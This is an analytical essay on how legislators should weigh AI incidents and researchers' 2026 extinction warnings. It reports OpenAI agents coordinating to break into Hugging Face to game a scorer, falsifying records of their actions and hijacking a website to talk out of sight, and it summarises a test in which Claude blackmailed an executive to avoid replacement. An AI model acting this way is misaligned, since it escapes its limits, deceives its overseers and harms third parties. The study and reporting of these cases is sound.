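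## The Hugging Face attack as evidence for lawmakers

The senators at Kokotajlo's hearing were most interested in a July 2026 attack in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. Unlike the events in a scenario, the attack left records that investigators could examine.

### What the agents did

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of problems that measures how well AI systems can exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the problems were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and some 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less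 than a week. People had previously thought that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents' written reasoning suggests that the break-in grew out of an attempt to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce a correct-looking answer to any problem. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never included that check.

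Agents knowingly went beyond their assigned task and tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

The known damage was modest. The agents stole credentials and internal datasets, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines they had compromised. It reported the attack to law enforcement. When it announced the break-in on July 16, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It also described a problem that lawmakers might not expect: the commercial AI models it first used to investigate refused to analyse records of the attack, so its staff switched to a model they could run themselves.

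Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew yet whose agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on July 21.

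### What remains unclear

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but used free access to AI models worth about $400,000 for their experiments. OpenAI gave them around 1,300 transcripts, far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

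OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that, while writing and editing, it considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. A commenter on a LessWrong copy of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that investigators need the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and that Congress should consider requiring both for severe incidents.

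Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how far the wording encouraged the agents to succeed at any cost. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. It also tested them without the safeguards it uses in public products. A sceptical senator could reasonably conclude that customers' agents are less likely to behave this way. A worried senator could reply that companies will keep running their strongest systems internally, with fewer safeguards, before anyone outside sees them.

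*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) relays a Reuters report of another incident, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI executives knew about it for weeks before the public found out in September. The outside team could not investigate this incident or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### From the attack to a private Senate briefing

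Senators were at least quick to ask for meetings. The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* reports that Mark Warner arranged to see the heads of OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia within days of the disclosure, though his office would not say what they planned to discuss. On August 10, independent senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, citing OpenAI's loss of control alongside news that scientists had used AI to create new viruses.

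Sanders then invited every senator to a private briefing on September 16. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, names three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk; and Cotra, who had just investigated the attack. The attack was one reason for the meeting, but Sanders's invitation also cited Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic because he thought neither it nor OpenAI took the dangers seriously.

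The panel was not balanced. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted beforehand that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Cotra could give senators first-hand evidence, but she also had a strong view of what it meant. In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she had called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

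There appears to be no public list of the senators who attended or record of what the speakers told them. Hinton attended, and *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), a Greek news report, says he warned on his way out that there was perhaps a year left to set limits on AI. This is a deadline rather than a probability or a scenario, and it is hard to check because people could still disagree in September 2027 about whether it was too late. Three days after the briefing, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that decides whether drugs are safe enough to sell, and that he thought concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. He has campaigned for years to bring about that change, so his impression is weak evidence.

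A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The bill was not a result of the briefing, since Sanders had announced the proposed ban before the briefing, on September 3 (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). By the end of the month, the Senate's bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

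The attack drew attention and gave Sanders a strong example for a position he already held. It is unknown whether it changed the mind of any senator who had not been worried before.

### How far one attack should move an estimate

Even a senator who accepts all of METR's findings still has to decide what they imply about a much larger danger. Bayes' rule gives the answer if the senator can say how likely the attack was under each possibility. Suppose the senator gives a 5% chance to the claim that an AI company will one day cause a catastrophe by losing control of its systems. Suppose also that an attack like this one had a 60% chance of happening by now if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The new probability is

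P(danger given the attack) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 14%.

Only the ratio between the 60% and the 20% matters. Chances of 6% and 2% would give the same result, because the attack would still be three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. So the estimate nearly triples, but the senator should still think a catastrophe is unlikely. The table shows the new estimate for other starting points and ratios.

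| Estimate before the attack | Attack 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real | 3 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 14% | 34% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% | 87% |

Two senators can therefore learn the same facts, reason correctly and still disagree widely. Most of the argument is about the ratio, which nobody can look up. People who think AI is controllable had also expected AI-driven hacking, and Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched what its industry had been forecasting, which brings the ratio closer to one. The agents' cooperation and their attempts to falsify records raise it, because they are less surprising if AI systems are hard to control. The impossible problems and missing safeguards lower it.

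The ratio also depends on the claim. The attack is very strong evidence that an AI company can miss an attack by its own agents, but much weaker evidence about extinction. A senator who moved from 5% to 14% on extinction because OpenAI's monitoring was poor would have used a ratio that applies to a different claim.

Repetition can inflate an estimate too. By September a legislator could have read Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's report, METR's report and dozens of news stories. Later reports added details that could change the ratio, but they all described one attack. If the legislator counted three of them as separate attacks and tripled the odds each time, 5% would become 59%. Even the hijacking of the German website should count for less than independent evidence, because the same company had trained and supervised the agents in both cases.

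### Vivid events and quiet years

People's reactions to floods suggest how long the effect of an incident might last. The economist Justin Gallagher found in a 2014 study that flood insurance purchases in American communities jumped in the year after a flood, then gradually fell back to their old level. Purchases rose about a third as much in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The risk of flooding had not fallen in the years after the flood, so residents seem to have given the flood too much weight at first, too little later, or both.

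Officials could treat AI incidents the same way. A law passed in the month after an attack may focus too narrowly on it, for example by regulating hacking tests but ignoring other internal uses of AI. If nothing as dramatic happens for two years, the same officials may conclude that the danger has passed.

A period without incidents is evidence of safety, but often weak evidence. The space shuttle programme completed 24 flights without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the safe record was only weak evidence for the managers' estimate.

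By the same arithmetic, if no AI system had attacked anyone by now, the senator who began at 5% should have lowered the estimate to 2.6%, because that outcome had a 40% chance if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it is not. But if only half of such attacks ever become public, hearing of none would have a 70% chance in the dangerous case and a 90% chance in the safe one, and the estimate should fall only to 3.9%. A company may stay silent about an incident, as OpenAI did about the German website. It may also fail to notice an attack, and OpenAI took about a week to find out about one by hundreds of its own agents.

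This is a good argument for mandatory incident reporting, whatever a legislator thinks about extinction. Without it, officials cannot tell a safe year from one in which companies kept quiet. Knowing how many agents were running in total would also help. The 700 attackers were a few percent, at most, of the agents OpenAI launched, but more than half of those that found the message board. The behaviour therefore looks rare overall but seems to have spread easily once agents could communicate, although agents that were already trying to cheat were probably the most likely to find the board.

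### What a measured trend adds

Officials need repeated measurements to judge when a more serious incident might become possible, because a single incident provides little evidence about that. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

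If the doubling continued at that rate for a year, time horizons would grow about tenfold, because 2 to the power of 12/3.6 is roughly 10. A 27-hour horizon would become about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. An agency that needs 18 months to write a rule can use this forecast, but not a single attack, to consider what systems the rule will have to govern when it takes effect and to check next November whether progress has slowed.

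But the trend has limits too. METR measures what a system can do, not what it will do, so OpenAI could not have predicted from a time horizon that its agents would attack Hugging Face. The longest time horizons come from tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas much government work has no clear answer. An AI system that completes a task half the time is also unsuitable for many jobs. Extending the trend for five years gives an implausibly large number, so it is better suited to planning one or two years ahead.

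A trend is also less vivid than an attack. No published experiment seems to have tested whether legislators respond more to a graph of capabilities than to an incident, so we can't assume that the trend is more persuasive just because it is a better guide to planning.

### Demonstrations in front of officials

Some people have tried to make AI capabilities vivid by demonstrating them to officials. In May 2023 Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on AI, which he was chairing, by playing a statement in what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Everyone in the room could judge for themselves how convincing it was, which is an advantage over hearing a percentage. That September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for licensing advanced AI, but Congress did not enact it. The demonstration cannot be what persuaded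 Blumenthal, since he had arranged it.

The same spring, the biochemist Rocco Casagrande brought a box of test tubes to a meeting with White House officials. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and that a chatbot had told Casagrande what to use. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included measures on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The briefing may have helped, but the government had already issued guidance on such screening in 2010, long before chatbots could give advice on biology.

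The test tubes made the danger easier to picture but added no evidence about it. To judge the risk, officials needed to know how much the chatbot helped compared with a search engine, how often its advice was right, and whether a person without Casagrande's training could have followed it. Only controlled tests can answer those questions. The organiser of a live demonstration can also rehearse it and choose the example that works best, so officials who see one success do not know how many attempts it took.

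### Whether staged tests exaggerate the danger

Critics make a similar complaint about published safety tests. In 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which AI models managed email at a fictional company. The models learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's leading model, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and said it knew of no such case in real use. A legislator who hears only "96%" could badly overestimate how often AI systems blackmail people.

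Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed the objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers claimed to have taught apes language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions, and were too quick to describe behaviour in human terms. This is a serious criticism of individual tests, especially ones that show bad behaviour without measuring how often it happens when nothing in the setup encourages it.

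Evaluators reply that staged tests, like car crash tests, are meant to find failures before they hurt anyone, not to measure how often they happen. They also have evidence that staging can hide danger. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. Anthropic did not control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, one would expect the opposite result if the model had simply been acting out a role for its testers.

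The Hugging Face attack strengthens the evaluators' case in one respect, because the agents attacked another company without anyone at OpenAI writing a plot to tempt them into it. But it also supports the critics, because the setting was still unusual and the attack provides little evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. An official who sees a staged result can ask the evaluators for the rate in a comparable test without the temptation. If the model blackmails the executive in 96% of runs with a threat of replacement and almost never without one, the official has learned which situations to keep such systems out of and has no reason to expect blackmail everywhere else.

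## The September 2026 extinction warnings

Seven weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone. One resigned to give the warning, and the other estimated the probability. Neither described in detail how this would happen, so the reaction in Congress is the closest thing to a real-world test of whether a bare probability moves policymakers. It is a poor test, because much else happened in the same week.

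### What Coxon and Hubinger claimed

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. In a widely quoted sentence, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. According to Maxwell, he also said that many executives and senior researchers use sensible-sounding language with the press but express fear in private.

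Coxon was mainly reporting what his colleagues believed, and "could" might mean a chance of 1% or 60%. He gave a little more detail in interviews, and WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) quotes him on AI that gets smarter without human involvement, hacks critical infrastructure and builds biological weapons capable of causing extinction. He did not connect these capabilities in a chain of events, so a legislator could not tell where a law might help.

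Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes later, according to the posts' timestamps. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it behave as people intend) and was not clearly on track to have one. He was concerned about future systems that improve themselves. Maxwell's summary adds the condition "without proper safeguards" to the 10%, but Hubinger's post does not include it. His figure presumably allows for any safeguards he expects companies and governments to adopt.

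The two warnings also cover different periods. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% would imply a chance of about 4% by the end of 2030. A legislator who combined the two warnings into "10% by the end of the decade" would more than double the implied risk.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon offered no proof and nothing specific that regulators could act on. The second complaint is slightly overstated, since Coxon's sixth post suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. The complaint about proof is stronger. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it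 cut corners later.

### Proposals and refusals in Congress

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Some didn't say what action they wanted. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up", as BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports. Others had proposals, often ones they had prepared earlier.

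| Proposal | Main supporters | Older than the warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| A special session of Congress on AI | Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | Apparently not |
| A select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego and Ted Lieu (Democrats) | Unclear |
| A "kill switch" that lets a person shut down any AI system | Lieu and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Almost certainly |
| A ban on superintelligence | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Yes |

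Sanders had suggested his ban five days before Coxon resigned. The kill-switch bill was already in the news the day after Coxon's posts, while the House was in recess, so Lieu and Moran are very unlikely to have written it in response. The warnings drew more attention to both proposals but did not prompt them. Moran was also more cautious than the bill's name suggests, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and calling for prudent policymaking.

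The select committee had the widest support, although some members privately worried that it would take work from existing committees. The case for it also depended least on anyone's estimate of extinction risk. A legislator who puts the risk at 0.1% can still want a committee that understands AI, but would need a much higher estimate, or some other reason, to ban superintelligence permanently.

A policymaker could support the select committee without believing Coxon's warning. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The Democrat still supported the select committee, partly because it would save their staff from having to learn about AI in depth. The scepticism may be a sensible habit for someone whom lobbyists constantly try to alarm, but it would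 lead the member to discount a well-supported warning as heavily as a baseless one.

Three Republican senators instead questioned the companies' motives. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published on September 23, Ted Cruz said that giant companies seemed to be asking for regulation to protect their market dominance. Rick Scott said that when he was governor, businesses asked him for regulation because they did not want competition. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own future security products. He still wanted them to direct their engineers towards safety, but saw no need to slow down while China was not slowing down.

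Two weeks earlier, Cruz had called Coxon's posts "scary as hell", according to paddo, and had pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". He may have become less worried, or he may have believed all along that the danger was real and that large companies would exploit it. His earlier and later remarks are compatible, so they are weak evidence that his alarm faded.

### Estimates from 0.12% to more than half

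Hubinger's estimate is well above the typical answer in surveys but not unusual among people who worry about AI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that, the day after Coxon's posts, Geoffrey Hinton called 10% a reasonable estimate. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the more pessimistic view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. The table also includes a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and two older sets of estimates.

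| Date | Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | 10% is "reasonable" |
| 2025 | MIRI | Extinction, if superintelligence is built with current methods | The expected outcome |
| 2024 | Concerned group in the institute's study | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
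| 2024 | Sceptical group in the same study | The same | 0.12% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe loss of human power | Median of 5% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the persuasion tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median of 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | Median of 0.38% |

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes, conditions and periods. An "existential catastrophe" can include a permanent collapse that leaves survivors, and MIRI's forecast is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. Spread evenly, more than 10% over a decade is at least 1% a year, whereas 3% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 0.04% a year. Hubinger's annual figure is therefore about 27 times higher, although the raw percentages differ only by a factor of about three. This comparison is rough, because few forecasters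 expect the risk to be spread evenly.

A median also doesn't show how many experts share Hubinger's level of concern. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, though the survey covered many subjects besides extinction.

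Hinton's support adds less than it seems to. Bensinger and colleagues quote him recommending a figure of 10% over 20 years to governments, but also saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. He explained that he usually gave a lower number because other people thought the risk was smaller. His 10% therefore partly reflects other people's opinions, and a senator should not treat it as independent confirmation of Hubinger's figure.

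### What a 10% estimate rests on

Hubinger did not show a calculation in his post. His figure of 10% could come from multiplying three estimates, such as a 50% chance that companies build self-improving superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that they have not learned to control it by then, and a 40% chance that an uncontrolled system kills everyone. Estimates of 30%, 20% and 10% would give 0.6%. A legislator who hears only the final number cannot tell which estimate to question.

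Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their essay that such probabilities are too unreliable for policy. They considered three ways to justify an estimate: counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents; using a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path; and relying on personal judgment. Only personal judgment is available for AI extinction, which has no comparable past events and no such theory. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who choose to work on AI risk were more worried than average to begin with.

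Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, applied a similar argument to Hubinger. Gold argued that when journalists and other non-technical listeners hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume that an established field produced the number. Gold also objected that Hubinger graduated only in 2019, which is a weaker point because nobody has decades of experience with systems like these.

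The essay *red teaming existential risk from ai* adds that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy. Hubinger's forecast extends twice that far. The essay also argues that human extinction has a base rate of zero. That base rate is useful for estimating natural dangers. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, or 30,000 decades, so a natural danger with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone each decade would probably have done so by now. But none of those decades had superintelligent AI, so they provide almost no evidence about how dangerous a decade with it would be.

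One good reply to these objections, from Hickman, was that numbers let other people check who has been right. This works for predictions about AI progress, but not for extinction itself. Suppose someone considers Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% equally credible today. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should still give Hubinger's figure a 47% chance of being the better one, because he also thought survival was likely.

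A better reply is that if researchers explained what could go wrong without a "made-up probability", as Gold wants, each listener would supply their own. Sherman Kent's colleagues did this when they gave "a serious possibility" odds ranging from 20% to 80%. Zeteo quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI saying, in the days after Coxon's posts, that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes. This answer is honest, but it would not help a minister compare AI with a pandemic.

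Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is very small, which seems the best use of such disputed estimates. Mandatory incident reporting is probably worthwhile whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%, but a permanent ban is much harder to justify at the lower figure. An official can reasonably take Hubinger's number as a reason to pay attention to the subject, but it is too uncertain to use in deciding how much economic growth to give up.

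People can also agree on a rule without agreeing on the risk. In a note about AI that helps build its successors, Narayanan doubted that an "intelligence explosion" was near. He expected people to remain essential for work that nobody can specify as a task, even after AI can do all the tasks. But he argued that fully automated self-improvement, the process Hubinger fears, could upset the balance of control between people and AI, and that it was a better target for regulation than computing power.

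### Why forecasters stayed apart

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether sceptics and worriers disagree only because they have not heard each other's arguments, in which case a long conversation should bring them closer. It brought together 22 people, divided into a concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters. They discussed the evidence and worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

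Neither group moved much towards the other. The concerned group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of their best questions was whether an evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point on average, though a surprising answer could narrow it further. The Hugging Face attack involved related behaviour, but breaking into a company does not show that an AI system can survive independently.

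The researchers found that most of the disagreement came from different starting assumptions about how quickly the world changes and how hard it would be to kill everyone, rather than from misunderstanding or different expectations about the next few years. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The concerned group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

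The study had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so the study cannot show how common either view is. It does suggest that if Hubinger and a superforecaster testified on opposite sides at a hearing, both would end with roughly the estimates they started with. Senators might learn more by asking each witness what evidence would change their estimate.

### Whether the number moved anyone

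Coxon's first post, which contained no probability, had over 150 million views by September 10, while Hubinger's reply had about 40 million. Coxon's post saying that AI could kill everyone, the claim Hubinger was endorsing, had 24 million. Hubinger's reply may have attracted more attention than that post because of the 10% figure, or because Anthropic's head of alignment science had publicly agreed with someone who had just accused the company of recklessness.

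The 10% figure was also familiar. Hinton had been suggesting it to governments, and many researchers had given similar answers in 2023. If the number were enough to alarm Congress, it should have caused a similar rush then. None of the members Solender quoted mentioned it. They discussed urgency, committees and which party was to blame. Some may have found 10% shocking without saying so, but there is no sign they would have responded differently to 3% or 30%.

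The recent attack probably mattered more. Forlini thought it had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue when they were already anxious about jobs and data centres. It also helped prompt the warning. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Coxon told Wired such incidents helped spur him to speak out, although he considered the problem broader. Legislators who responded to Coxon were therefore also responding, in part, to the attack.

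Two security specialists drew a different conclusion from the same incidents, and neither treated the attack as evidence of extinction risk. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents had generally been security failures, and that better security practice might be an easier place to start than alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was more worried about what 10,000 cooperating agents could do.

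Other alarming news arrived in the same few days. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) lists reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before attacking Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had halted several scientists' efforts that could have led to biological weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist also called for "extreme caution" that week. No reporter could isolate the effect of one number amid all this news.

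### Insiders, equity and motive

Coxon was a good witness to what his colleagues believed because his job let him hear what they said in private. Several people publicly confirmed his account, including Samuel Marks and Anna Wang of Anthropic and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. But people who agreed had more reason to reply than people who did not, so their posts cannot show what share of AI researchers hold this view.

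His job is weaker evidence that the belief is true. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) argued that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any concern, and that the step from recent incidents to extinction "feels very religious". If colleagues influence one another, ten frightened employees provide much less evidence than ten people who reached the same conclusion separately. But employees see new models before anyone else, so some of their shared fear may come from evidence that outsiders lack.

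Coxon worked at Anthropic only briefly. He told Mills that he had been there for four months and left two months before he would have received his first equity. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion after "six weeks on the job". Even if Coxon was there for four months, he spent most of the three years he mentioned at OpenAI. He trained models and did not specialise in safety.

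Giving up the equity makes it less likely that Coxon was trying to raise Anthropic's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might gain if a competitor suffered, but he had criticised OpenAI too and suggested a ban that would hurt both companies. The sacrifice is therefore fairly good evidence that he was sincere, but hardly any evidence of danger, since sincere people also give up money for mistaken beliefs. paddo also notes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. He had clearly planned the announcement, as most people with a serious accusation would.

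The suspicion about companies' motives is better founded when directed at their executives. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Wimbish and Dayen, writing from the left, objected that this would let the largest companies coordinate, and suggested that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason they wanted a slowdown. Wimbish and Dayen wanted the government to use existing laws. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but according to paddo his essay ruled out halting model training.

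However, the companies did not want the same rules. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. This split would be unlikely if the companies shared a plan to capture regulators. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it profits. A senator who suspects a company's motive should look for independent evidence, such as outside tests, and be wary of rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

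### From September to December

On September 10 President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he stressed the danger of falling behind China. He also called the dangers of AI a "hoax". Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), published on September 18, reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW they took the risks seriously. Five days later, the same outlet reported that Republicans were scoffing at the warnings. Both accounts can be accurate, because reporters spoke to whichever members were willing to talk, but neither shows what most Republicans thought. By September 29 Trump was announcing the companies' voluntary safety commitments, so he was at least willing to be seen acting on the subject.

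Congress also had little time to act, as the House had four working days left before the November elections when the warnings appeared. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres, and told CNN that he favoured a "partnership" with AI companies. Many Democrats said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won. That was realistic for a party out of power, but it also let members sound urgent without having to vote.

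Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23 would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Neither that bill nor the kill-switch bill appears to have become law by early December.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI was a newly prominent issue, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, but candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These are close to the themes that did best in the Seismic Foundation's message test, where extinction came last. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* said AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. It considered strong AI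 legislation much more likely than before, though Trump would still have to sign it.

Attention to AI therefore lasted at least three months, and the change of majority gives Democrats a chance to keep their September promises. It is less clear whether anyone's views on extinction lasted as long. No one appears to have asked members of Congress for their own probability of extinction, in September or since, and a hearing in 2027 could be about chatbots and electricity prices rather than extinction.

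The British response stayed closer to the original warning. In September, after Coxon and Hubinger spoke out, former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligent AI. In a November 30 speech, published by his office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents.

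Burnham described the process that Hubinger fears, but this doesn't show that Hubinger's 10% estimate persuaded him. There had been many more incidents and warnings in the intervening twelve weeks. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.
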